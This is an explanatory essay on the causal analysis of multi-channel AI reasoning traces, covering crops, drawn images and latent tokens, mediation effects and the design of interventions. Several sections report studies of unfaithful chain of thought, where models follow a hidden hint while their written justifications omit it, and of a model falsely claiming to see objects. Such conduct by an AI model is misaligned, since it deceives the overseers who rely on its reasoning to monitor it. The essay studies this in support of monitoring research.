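# Which Channel of a Multi-Channel Reasoning Trace Carries the Causal Weight

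## Channels in a reasoning trace, and what it means for one to matter

A reasoning trace is everything an AI model writes, draws, requests or receives between a question and its final answer. Early reasoning models produced traces of text alone, called a chain of thought, in which they worked through a problem before answering. Traces can now include other kinds of content. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented two models, o3 and o4-mini, that could crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. Many other models now work this way, and some draw pictures of their own or carry out steps in internal vectors that never become words. Each kind of content, in the input or in the trace, is a channel.

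Some of what appears in a reasoning trace may not have helped to produce the answer, though people who read traces to check answers and watch for misbehaviour tend to assume that all of it did. For example, a model can request a close-up of a photograph, describe it, and then give the answer it would have given without the close-up.

### One trace, channel by channel

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a market square and asks when the bakery on the far side closes. The hours are on a sign in the bakery's door, which is a few dozen pixels across in a picture several thousand pixels wide. So far there are two channels, the question text and the input image, both from the user.

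The model begins with written reasoning, noting that the bakery is to the left of the fountain and that the sign is too small to read. It then writes a request to a zoom tool, with the coordinates of the door. The request is also text, so it belongs to the same channel, even though it is addressed to a program. The tool, which is ordinary software outside the model, cuts out the rectangle, enlarges it and places the crop in the trace. Anything a tool returns is an observation, including search results and the output of code. The model chose which area to enlarge, but it did not generate the contents of the crop.

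Suppose a lamp post hides some of the digits on a sign, and a model draws a clean picture of the sign with those digits filled in. The model generates every pixel of this picture, and the digits may be wrong. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines ThinkMorph, a model that makes such a picture by starting from random noise and refining it over 49 steps. ThinkMorph then takes the finished picture as input and continues writing.

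The last channel consists of latent tokens. A language model normally ends each step with a vector, its hidden state, uses it to choose a word, and takes that word as input to the next step. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a mode in which the model skips this choice and takes the vector itself as its next input. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a special marker switches this mode on and the designers usually fix the number of latent tokens in advance. After a few latent tokens, the model returns to words and answers that the bakery closes at 18:00.

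| Channel | In the example | Who produces it | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | "When does the bakery close?" | User | Yes |
| Input image | The photograph | User | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Remarks about the sign; the zoom request | Model | Yes |
| Observation | The crop of the door | Tool, at the model's request | Yes |
| Drawn image | The completed sign | Model | Yes |
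| Latent tokens | A few vectors before the answer | Model | No |

Most real systems use only some of these channels. DeepEyes, an open model that appears in many of the audits, combines text with crops, ThinkMorph combines text with drawn images, and Monet combines text with latent tokens. There is some evidence that adding such channels helps. In *Visual Thoughts*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the original image to slow external memory and the intermediate steps to a cache holding the few details the question needs. Accuracy fell when they removed the cached content and made models go back to the image. Replacing the missing pictures with written descriptions raised accuracy again, but less than the pictures themselves did.

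### Why a channel can be present and do nothing

A model builds its trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule as $T_{t+1} \sim M(I, q, H_t)$. The model $M$ uses the image $I$, the question $q$ and the history $H_t$ of earlier text, actions and returned pictures to compute a probability for each possible continuation, then samples the next piece of text $T_{t+1}$.

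The model represents each word and each small patch of an image as a vector. At every layer, each position gathers a weighted mixture of the vectors at the positions before it, and the model computes the weights afresh from the vectors themselves, using learned parameters. A weight can be close to zero, and even a large weight may bring in something that later layers never turn into a different answer. Conditioning on a crop therefore means only that the crop was available to the computation, just as $y$ is an input to the function $f(x, y) = x + 0 \cdot y$ but has no effect on its output.

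The photograph stays in the context after the crop is added, so the model can arrive at the bakery's closing time by more than one path. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three: directly from the question and the photograph, through the content of the crop, and through the zoom request alone, as when zooming itself makes the model surer of its first guess. A bypass is a path that avoids the channel being tested.

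Bypasses are hard to close because information moves between positions as it passes up through the layers. In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B partway through its layers, discarded the vectors at the image positions, and had the remaining layers answer from the vectors at the question's words alone. Accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 75.9% when nothing was discarded. It fell to 35.6% when the question vectors came from a run without the image. By that depth, the question vectors already held nearly all the image information needed to answer.

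### Changing a channel from outside

Inspecting a trace cannot show which channel the answer depended on, so researchers replace the content of one channel, hold the rest of the context fixed, and let the model continue. *Reframe* (2026) reports a clean version of this experiment. The model receives a ready-made zoom request with identical text before and after it, and only the returned picture varies. In one condition the picture shows the region that holds the answer, and in the others it is uninformative. Any difference in the answers must then come from what the picture shows, so it is a content effect. A presence effect is a change that occurs because the channel is there at all, whatever its content.

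Presence effects can be large. Wang and colleagues stopped traces before and after each zoom and measured how far the correct option led the strongest wrong one in probability. They used V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. In DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.412 after the crop the model had requested and by 0.359 after a crop from elsewhere in the same photograph, so most of the gain came with the request and a picture of any kind. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so the gain depended almost wholly on what the crop showed.

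A channel is epiphenomenal if changing its content, alone or together with other channels, makes no difference to the answer. The word comes from the philosophy of mind, where it describes mental events that physical events cause but which cause nothing themselves. Testing each channel alone can miss its effect, because two channels can carry the same information. Suppose the model has copied "closes 18:00" from an image crop into its written reasoning. If an experimenter changes only one of the two, the answer may stay the same because the other still contains the closing time. The experimenter would then see an effect only by changing both.

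Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use "epiphenomenal" less strictly in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They found that a reasoning model's confidence in its final answer tends to jump at a single sentence, often well before the reasoning ends. They call the sentences after the jump epiphenomenal because the answer's probability hardly changes again, even where the text reads like careful rechecking. But when they altered half of the numbers in those sentences, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in only 72% of traces. Altering these sentences can evidently change the answer, so they are not epiphenomenal on the strict definition.

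Drawn images behave similarly. On MMVP, a set of questions about pairs of similar-looking pictures, Lu and colleagues found that ThinkMorph scored 81.3% with its own drawings, 81.0% without them, and 73.0% with random noise in place of each drawing. They also found that whether a channel matters on one task does not carry over to another. In grid mazes, leaving out the drawing cut the same model's accuracy from 72.2% to 24.2%. The claim that drawn images are epiphenomenal can therefore be tested only for a specific model and task.

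### Informative, used, accurate, faithful

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish four properties of a channel. A channel is informative if the answer could be read from it, used if changing its content changes the answer, accurate if its content is true, and faithful if it reflects what caused the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives a formal version for written reasoning. Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the written reasoning and $A$ is the answer.

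- *Sufficiency*: the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one has read the reasoning, $H(A \mid C)$, is low. This corresponds to "informative".
- *Necessity*: $A$ depends causally on $C$. This corresponds to "used", and it is the only one of the three that calls for an intervention.
- *Completeness*: given the reasoning, the prompt has almost nothing to add about the answer, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. In other words, there is no bypass.

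Jia and colleagues argue that the three are logically independent and that faithful reasoning needs all of them. Truth is not one of the three, so accuracy has to be treated as a separate property.

**Informative but not used.** The crop shows the bakery's sign legibly, but the model had already made out the hours in the full photograph. *$R^2$* (2026) warns its annotators that a correct answer after a crop does not prove that the crop helped. A channel can also go unused because it contains little to use, as with Monet's latent tokens. When Li and colleagues gave the model only these tokens and 30 questions about the same image regions, it did worse than guessing from the question text.

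**Used but not accurate.** The model draws the sign with a wrong digit and copies the digit into its answer. Something like this seems to happen to ThinkMorph on V\*, where Lu and colleagues measured 58.1% accuracy with fully rendered drawings, 64.9% with none, and 64.4% with rough eight-step versions generated from the same noise. The content of the full drawings made the answers worse. A model can also depend on a channel without benefiting from it, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. It correctly answered 94 of 100 questions about objects in 3D scenes by reasoning in text alone, 91 when an external program carried out its requested edits to the picture and returned the results, and 75 when the returned pictures were wrong.

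A trace is **faithful but not accurate** when, for example, the model misreads a 16:00 sign, writes "18:00", and answers 18:00 because of what it wrote. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" differently, to describe a model whose text agrees with the crop it received. In the terms above, that is accuracy of the written reasoning. DeepEyes does badly by that measure. When given crops that did not contain the object in question, it wrote that it could see the object 98.8% of the time. CodeV, another zooming model, made the opposite error and denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it.

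**A trace can be accurate but not faithful.** A model may switch to option B because the prompt says a professor favours it, then write a justification that is true throughout but never mentions the professor. On science questions where such a hint had changed the answer, Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. More generally, a correct answer is weak evidence of faithful reasoning. Among traces that ended correctly, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts 605 as faithful and 185 as unfaithful. Images in a trace can also mislead about the grounds for an answer. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) describes a jigsaw puzzle in which ThinkMorph first chose the wrong piece, then drew the puzzle with that piece in it and took the drawing as confirmation.

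Unfaithful reasoning can still be worth reading. The evaluation organisation METR ran the hint experiment with mathematics problems too hard for the models to solve unaided, and reported the results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). In one of the paper's made-up illustrations, a model attributes a calculation to a dream when it came from a clue in the prompt. The attribution is false, but the reasoning still includes the steps of the calculation. A second model, reading only the problem, the reasoning and the output, caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used, and correctly identified 96.2% of those with no clue. The meaning of "informative" has shifted slightly here, from revealing the answer to revealing how the model got it, which is what matters to someone monitoring a model.

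### Where the question came from

These experiments combine two older lines of research. One is about models that make little use of the image when answering questions about it, and rely instead on what the question's wording makes likely. The other is about written reasoning, and its two standard references, according to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, are both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar prompts that differed in some biasing feature, and found that the feature changed the answers but the written reasoning never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

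The two lines of research became hard to separate once crops began to appear in the middle of the reasoning. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, pointed out that work on models neglecting images had looked almost entirely at input images and hardly at those a model retrieves while reasoning. They corrupted one channel at a time in traces from DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, either inserting mistakes into the text or replacing each crop with a different part of the photograph. Accuracy changed far more when they corrupted the text. The comparison is not quite even, because a model given a wrong crop still has the whole photograph, while a mistake inserted into the text can lead it directly to a wrong answer.

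## Defining a channel's causal contribution

Liu and colleagues left the photograph in view, so they measured only what a crop adds to the full image. A crop may add very little even if it would be enough to answer the question on its own. Every experiment of this kind blocks some routes from a channel to the answer and leaves others open, and the result means little unless we know which. Researchers usually map these routes with a causal graph, which has a node for each quantity and an arrow from one node to another wherever changing the first can directly change the second.

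### The causal graph of a trace

In the bakery example, the nodes are the question text $Q$, the photograph $I$, the model's opening remarks $R_1$, the zoom request $T$, the crop $O$, the remarks after the crop $R_2$, and the answer $Y$. Every node except $Q$ and $I$ has an equation:

$$R_1 = f(Q, I) \qquad T = f(Q, I, R_1) \qquad O = g(I, T)$$

$$R_2 = f(Q, I, R_1, T, O) \qquad Y = f(Q, I, R_1, T, O, R_2)$$

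Here $f$ is the model and $g$ is the zoom tool. The model conditions on its whole context, so everything earlier in the trace has an arrow into everything the model writes later. The tool receives only the photograph and the coordinates, so the question can affect the crop only through the request.

Wang and colleagues use equations much like these, but without a separate node for written reasoning. That reasoning can still affect the outcome, and in their graph, whatever the model writes alongside a zoom request effectively counts as part of the request.

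An intervention on the crop, written $do(O = o')$, replaces the equation for $O$ with the fixed value $o'$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. The crop no longer depends on the request, but the later remarks and the answer can still depend on the crop.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions that researchers now apply to traces come from work on medicine and social science. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which can also cause clots, so the pill's overall effect on clotting combines a direct harm with an indirect benefit. Pregnancy is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome.

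Let $X$ be the channel that the experimenter changes from reference content $x^*$ to new content $x$, and let $M$ be a mediator. $M(x)$ is the value the mediator takes when $X = x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the outcome when the experimenter sets $X = x$ and $M = m$. The outcome can be accuracy or the probability of a particular answer, and $E$ is the average over questions.

- *Total effect*: $E[Y(x, M(x))] - E[Y(x^*, M(x^*))]$. Change $X$ and let everything later react.
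- *Controlled direct effect*: $E[Y(x, m)] - E[Y(x^*, m)]$. Change $X$ while holding $M$ at one chosen value $m$.
- *Natural direct effect*: $E[Y(x, M(x^*))] - E[Y(x^*, M(x^*))]$. Change $X$ but keep $M$ as it would have been without the change.
- *Natural indirect effect*: $E[Y(x^*, M(x))] - E[Y(x^*, M(x^*))]$. Leave $X$ alone and give $M$ the value it would have had after the change.

There is no controlled indirect effect, as Pearl points out, because holding variables constant can never shut off the direct arrow.

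In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) computed the natural direct and indirect effects of misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed preference for an answer. They used the written reasoning as the mediator and selected cases where it did not mention the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they took the reasoning a model had written with the hint and placed it after the same prompt with the hint removed. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted option for all three of their smaller models on all three question sets. The text therefore carried some of the hint's influence, apparently without mentioning it. But the automatic judge used to check for mentions caught only 31% of them, so some of the texts may have mentioned the hint.

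The route that carried more of the hint's influence varied by model. In gemma-3-4b-it, the direct effect was clearly larger on two of the question sets, while in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the indirect effect was larger on two. The result also depended on the kind of hint, with the direct effect generally dominating when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away.

The right quantity depends on what one wants to know. Someone deciding whether to pay for a zoom tool needs the total effect of having one. A monitor who wants to know how much of a hint's influence passes through the text needs the indirect effect. Pearl notes that the court in a discrimination case asks whether the employer would have decided differently had only the applicant's sex been different, which is a question about the natural direct effect.

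One might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total, but often they do not. Suppose the hinted option has these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 50% |
| Prompt with the hint | 30% | 90% |

The total effect is 80 points, the natural direct effect is 20 and the natural indirect effect is 40. The remaining 20 points appear only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present and reinforce each other. The reasoning accounts for half of the total if these points count towards the direct effect, and three quarters if they count towards the indirect effect. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call this choice somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. The problem goes away only when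 the effects add, as in a linear model.

### What rerunning a model makes possible

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because they combine two situations that never occur together. To find a drug's natural indirect effect through aspirin use, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken while on the drug. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that randomising the drug is not enough to separate the direct and indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each patient spends time both on and off the drug. If the drug and the mediator (here, aspirin) interact, randomising both is not enough either. Estimating the effects then requires assuming that the outcome under one treatment is independent of the mediator under the other. According to *On Partial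 Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), no experiment can enforce or test this assumption.

With a language model, the experimenter can record the value the mediator takes in the other situation by running the model with the hint and saving its reasoning. They then paste that reasoning under the prompt without the hint and record the answer. The untestable assumption also holds by construction, because the model draws fresh random numbers for every token, so once the text is fixed, the randomness that produced it is independent of the randomness in choosing the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes the wider point that researchers can see and set every value inside a neural network, which no one can do with a patient.

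Sampling makes single runs unreliable, since the same question can get different answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test of inserted reasoning with 50 questions and 100 samples per question for each model and condition. The experimenter also needs control over the trace. Wang and colleagues could not audit OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in this way because outsiders cannot see those models' token probabilities or replace what their tools return.

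### Several mediators in a row

Most traces have more than one mediator. The photograph affects the crop, the crop affects the remarks that follow, and all three affect the answer. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) define the effect along a chosen path by letting the arrows on that path carry the changed value while every other arrow carries the reference value.

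Suppose one wants only the influence that passes from the photograph to the crop, then to the later remarks, and then to the answer. Let $I$ be the real photograph and $I^*$ a blank one, and hold the opening remarks and the zoom request fixed. The effect is

$$E[Y(I^*, O(I^*), R_2(I^*, O(I)))] - E[Y(I^*, O(I^*), R_2(I^*, O(I^*)))]$$

To compute the first term, the experimenter gives the model the blank photograph and the real crop and lets it write its remarks. The experimenter then replaces the real crop with a blank one and asks for the answer. Any effect of the real crop on the answer must have come through the remarks.

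In this calculation the crop has two values at once, a real one for the remarks and a blank one for the answer. Avin and colleagues proved that ordinary controlled experiments cannot measure such an effect. Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors prescribe for it. No trial can show how patients would fare if they had the pneumonia that AZT causes but received only the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. In a trace, both crops are files, so the experimenter can show the real one for the remarks and then the blank one for the answer.

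Even when we can rerun the model, there is more than one way to divide the credit. With two mediators in sequence, a channel has four routes to the answer: through neither, through the earlier one alone, through the later one alone, and through both. Daniel and colleagues found exactly 24 ways to split the total effect among these routes. Each split can be thought of as an order for switching the routes from the reference value to the changed value, where each route is credited with the change in the outcome when it switches. Four routes can be switched in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* gives a coarser split with three parts, switching the direct route first, then both routes through the earlier mediator, then the route through the later mediator alone.

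If the routes interact, each route's share of the effect depends on the order used to split it. A claim such as "40% of the answer is due to the crop" therefore needs a stated order, or a rule for averaging over orders, to have a definite meaning. Daniel and colleagues think it is feasible to compute and compare all 24 splits for two mediators, but impractical even for three.

Testing a chain of mediators link by link can also mislead. Li and colleagues treat latent tokens as the middle of a chain from input to answer. They found that the tokens hardly varied with the input and that changing the tokens hardly altered the answer. Either weak link is enough to rule out much influence along the chain, but finding two strong links would not have established that influence. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder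 and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

The same can happen in a trace. When Mini-o3, another zooming model, requested a close-up of a glove in a photograph, Wang and colleagues gave it a crop from the wrong part of the image. The model wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, then requested a different area. If the new crop leads to the right answer, that answer depends on the retry, and the retry depends on the wrong crop. But a good crop at the start would have led to the same answer.

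### Redundancy, joint need and relay

Two channels can combine to produce an answer in several ways, and the simplest measurements do not distinguish between these ways. Suppose the two channels are the photograph and some text, and the bakery question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

In an example of redundancy, the sign in the photograph is legible and the user has also typed the closing time into a caption. Accuracy is 100% with either channel or both, and 25% with neither.

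In an example of joint need, the sign gives a different closing time for each season, the text says which season it is, and the four answer options are the four times on the sign. Accuracy is 100% with both channels and 25% with only one or neither.

In the *relay* case, the model reads the sign, writes the closing time into its reasoning and then answers from what it wrote. Removing the photograph after the model has written the time changes nothing, but removing it before the model starts writing lowers accuracy to 25%.

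| Run | Redundancy | Joint need | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and text both present | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photograph removed just before the answer | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Text removed just before the answer | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Both removed just before the answer | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Photograph removed at the start, model's own text written afresh | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The most common test removes one channel at a time and records the loss. If two channels are redundant, removing either one causes no loss, even though each could supply the whole answer. Two epiphenomenal channels would also show no loss, so telling the two cases apart requires changing both channels at once. If both channels are needed, removing either one loses all 75 points, so the losses add up to 150 points when the total effect is only 75.

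Shapley values avoid the problem of totals that do not add up. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to channels, the method starts with none, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and credits each channel with its average gain. Where $v$ is accuracy with the listed channels present, the photograph's value is

$$\phi_{\text{photo}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{photo}) - v(\text{none})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text})]$$

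Under redundancy, the photograph adds 75 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 37.5. Under joint need, it adds 0 if it comes first and 75 if it comes second, also an average of 37.5. The text gets 37.5 in both cases. The values now add up to 75, but they are the same for two channels that can replace each other and two that are useless apart. MM-SHAP, which scores how much a model relies on text versus images, is built from Shapley values. Daniel and colleagues arrived at the same weights by averaging over their 24 splits, and knew of no intuitive interpretation of the result for two or more mediators.

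One number per channel is therefore not enough. The first four runs in the table give the missing information, which we can summarise as an interaction. The interaction is the accuracy with both channels, minus the accuracy with each channel alone, plus the accuracy with neither. It is −75 under redundancy and +75 under joint need.

Identifying relay also requires the fifth run. Just before the answer, the photograph's direct effect and Shapley value are both zero. Its total effect is 75 points, all through the text. A slightly different model might write down the closing time but look at the sign again if its notes were removed. The first four runs would then give the same results as they do for redundancy. Only removing the photograph at the start would distinguish the two, because accuracy would be 25% with relay and 100% with redundancy.

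In that fifth run, Wang and colleagues replaced the pictures while the model was running, so it had to write its reasoning afresh. They considered replaying old traces with new pictures, but the old text would have leaked what the model had learned from the original pictures. Replaying only the zoom coordinates would have stopped the leak, but the model could not then have changed its next request in response to a bad crop.

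Real results will seldom be as clean as the table's. Mueller observes that several causes of one outcome in a neural network usually add up, so removing any one still has a measurable effect. A channel can also serve as a backup that matters only when another fails. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B requested a close-up and got a black picture instead. It described a technical problem, reasoned from the original photograph, and answered correctly. A test that only blanked the close-up would have found no effect here, whether or not the model would have used a good one.

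### One step, one trajectory or the whole policy

An experimenter must also decide how much of the run to change. Wang and colleagues compared three levels on the V\* questions. At the policy level, the model's overall way of working, they replaced its instructions with ones that offered no tools. At the trajectory level, they let the model use its tools but replaced every crop with one from elsewhere in the photograph. At the level of a single step, they measured how much more a real crop added to the correct option's lead than a wrong crop did, and called the difference Visual Evidence Gain.

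| Level | Comparison | Mini-o3 | DeepEyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Tools against no tools | +5.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Trajectory | All crops wrong against all crops real | −64.2 points | +0.5 points |
| Step | One real crop against one wrong crop | +0.063 in the lead | +0.053 in the lead |

Mini-o3 scored 87.8% with its tools and 82.3% without them. Wrong crops lowered its score by 64.2 points, to 23.6%, because the model kept trying again. Its average number of zooms rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and it reached the limit of 12 calls in 84.8% of runs. A run that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. When the experimenters made the model answer at the limit, accuracy rose to 36.6%, still far below its score without tools. The trajectory test measures how a model responds to a tool that keeps failing, which matters for reliability, rather than what the crops contribute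 in ordinary use.

The step test removes those reactions by measuring the model's preference as soon as the crop arrives. This also leaves out anything the crop would have contributed through later remarks. The test can therefore miss a relay, because a crop that helps only after the model has described it would score low.

### What an average over questions can hide

At the step level, Mini-o3 and DeepEyes have almost the same average effect, but the effects of individual crops are distributed very differently. In DeepEyes, 81% of crops moved the lead by less than 0.01 and 13% moved it by more than 0.1. In Mini-o3, the figures were 29% and 34%. An average near zero can come from a channel that has a small effect on every question, or from one that has no effect on most questions and decides the answer on a few.

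Wang and colleagues looked for such a minority by sorting runs into groups. The policy-level gain is then a sum, $\sum_b f_b \Delta_b$, where $f_b$ is a group's share of the runs and $\Delta_b$ is the gain from tools within it. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6.9 points overall. One group, with 20.9% of the runs, gained about 36 points and so contributed 7.6 points to the overall figure, while the other groups together lost slightly. The sorting accounts for part of this concentration, because a run entered the group only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct option. Even so, the 6.9-point average describes hardly any of the individual runs.

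Effects in opposite directions can also cancel. Liu and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong and applied McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If 20 questions go each way, the test shows no effect, although the channel determined the outcome of all 40. Accuracy also doesn't reflect a change from one wrong answer to another. Counting every changed answer detects both cases, provided one also counts how many answers change between two runs with nothing replaced.

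## Choosing what to replace a channel with, and how to read the result

An experimenter who removes content from a channel always leaves something in its place, even if only a gap, and both the loss and the substitute affect the model's answers. With a working zoom tool, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 91.1% of the V\* questions correctly. When Wang and colleagues made the tool return a black rectangle every time, the score fell to 61.8%. When the tool returned crops from elsewhere in the photograph, it fell to 30.4%. The contribution of the correct crops therefore appears to be 29 points on one test and 61 on the other, even though the model, questions and channel were the same.

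### Step 1: choose at least two replacements

| Replacement | In the bakery example | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No crop at all | The effect of having the channel | It also removes computation steps |
| Blank | A black rectangle | The content, with its place kept | The model may treat it as a tool failure |
| Noise | Random pixels | The same | Input unlike anything in training may break the model |
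| Content from another example | A crop of another door or another photograph | This content against ordinary content of the same kind | It may still hold the evidence |
| Plausible wrong version | A sign that reads 16:00 | Whether the answer follows the content | It measures the power to mislead, which may exceed the power to help |
| Fresh sample | A second drawing of the sign by the same model | How much the answer varies by chance | It usually carries much the same content, so it removes little |
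| Ideal content | A sharp, correct close-up | Whether the model can use good content | The model may never get such content in practice |

Omitting a channel is the simplest replacement and one of the hardest to interpret. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that reason with latent tokens. One of them, ILVR, scored 63% on V\* with its own tokens, 65% with vectors of zeros in their place, 61% with tokens made from an unrelated picture, and 46% with the tokens skipped. The loss from skipping therefore came from the missing steps, or from the unfamiliar jump over them, rather than from losing what the tokens contained. To keep the steps but remove the content, researchers can train a comparison model with pause tokens, placeholders that carry no information about the question.

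Omitting a channel can also distort the scoring. One version of Monet often stopped without giving a final answer in the expected format when its latent tokens were missing or disturbed. A scoring program would have counted these cases as errors, so Viveiros and colleagues added the opening words of a final answer and let the model complete them. Such scoring details can change measured accuracy by more than the effect under study does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting answers from its finished text.

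Noise and blanks have a different weakness, which is that they can make a channel's content look more important than it is. On GQA, a set of questions about objects in photographs and how they relate, another version of Monet scored 70.2% with its own latent tokens and 69.8% with tokens made from a different question's picture. It scored only 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with no latent tokens. Accuracy therefore depended on having familiar tokens in that position, but hardly on which ones. The tests with noise, zeros and no tokens would, on their own, have suggested that the model's own tokens were vital. Zeros can also change where a model's attention goes. In LanteRn, another of the four systems, the words after the latent tokens gave 2.23% of their attention to zeros, compared with 0.46% to the model's own tokens.

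Researchers who edit a model's internal vectors have already faced this problem. Their main method, activation patching, copies vectors from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that adding noise takes the model outside what it saw in training, and recommends swapping one ordinary prompt for another, such as one about the Eiffel Tower for one about the Colosseum. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push vectors outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the model does not otherwise use.

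An intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in language models. On one task, the usual check, which measures how far an edited vector lies from natural ones, did worse than chance at detecting interventions that worked through a planted pathway. The problem may be rare in practice, since at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on this kind of abnormal activity. But those are small, older text models, and the result may not carry over to models that reason with latent tokens.

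A crop from elsewhere in the same photograph looks natural but may still show the evidence. Liu and colleagues moved and resized the original box at random, and required the overlap between the two boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) to stay below a threshold such as 0.1. But a box eleven times as large as the original that contains all of it would still pass, because the overlap is only 1/11, or about 0.09. One remedy is to discard any replacement from which a separate model can answer the question. Another, which Liu and colleagues also used, is to keep the crop and mask only the annotated object inside it.

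The direction of the replacement also determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting bad content into a good run tests whether the original content was necessary, while putting good content into a bad run tests whether the good content is sufficient. Suppose the bakery's sign is legible in both the photograph and the crop. Blanking the crop doesn't change the answer, but adding a good crop to a run with a blurred photograph restores the correct answer. An experimenter who suspects redundancy should run both tests.

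### Step 2: match the doses before comparing channels

In Liu and colleagues' comparison of text with crops, planted mistakes in the text lowered accuracy on V\* by 13.1 points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner, while misplaced crops lowered it by 1.1 and 1.6. The two channels were not disturbed equally, so these results don't show that text matters five or ten times as much as crops.

The planted mistakes and the misplaced crops differed in kind, since only the mistakes were false statements. The visual equivalent of writing "the sign says 16:00" would be a crop edited to show 16:00, and the textual equivalent of a misplaced crop would be a true but irrelevant sentence about the fountain.

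The replacements also removed different amounts of evidence, because replacing a crop removes only the evidence it contained. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question from the crops alone, it succeeded on 59.4% of the questions for which DeepEyes had made crops and 41.0% of those for which Pixel-Reasoner had. On roughly six questions in ten, Pixel-Reasoner's real crops did not contain enough to answer the question, so replacing them could not have had much effect. The small effect is therefore due partly to where the model zooms and only partly to whether it uses the crops.

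There seems to be no standard method for matching doses across channels, but the same kind of reader can be used to match them. The experimenter either removes evidence from both channels or contradicts it in both. A separate model, the reader, then answers from each channel alone, before and after the corruption. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on the text but only from 60% to 50% on the crops, the text has received the stronger dose, and the experimenter weakens the text corruption or strengthens the crop corruption until the losses match. Restricting the comparison to questions that the reader could answer from either intact channel also helps. The match will only be approximate, because the reader and the model under test may not be able to notice the same things.

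Degrading a channel to several levels gives better evidence than degrading it to just one. Lu and colleagues made ThinkMorph's pictures progressively rougher by having it draw them in fewer steps from the same starting noise. In grid mazes, accuracy fell from 72.2% with the full 49 steps to 69.7% with eight, 57.8% with four, 39.0% with one and 24.2% with no drawing. On a set of jigsaw puzzles, accuracy at the same settings was 71.8%, 72.3%, 71.5%, 70.8% and 71.5%. A steady decline as the content degrades is hard to explain as a reaction to one odd replacement, and a flat line across five levels is better evidence of no effect than a single comparison. Comparing two channels by their whole curves also avoids having to find a pair of levels that match exactly.

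### Step 3: run a positive control

When a replacement changes nothing, the model may not need the channel, or the test may not work. The substitute crop might still show the sign, the readout might be too coarse, or a programming error might have left the original crop in place. A positive control separates these explanations by applying the same test to a task where the channel is known to be necessary. A working test must show an effect there.

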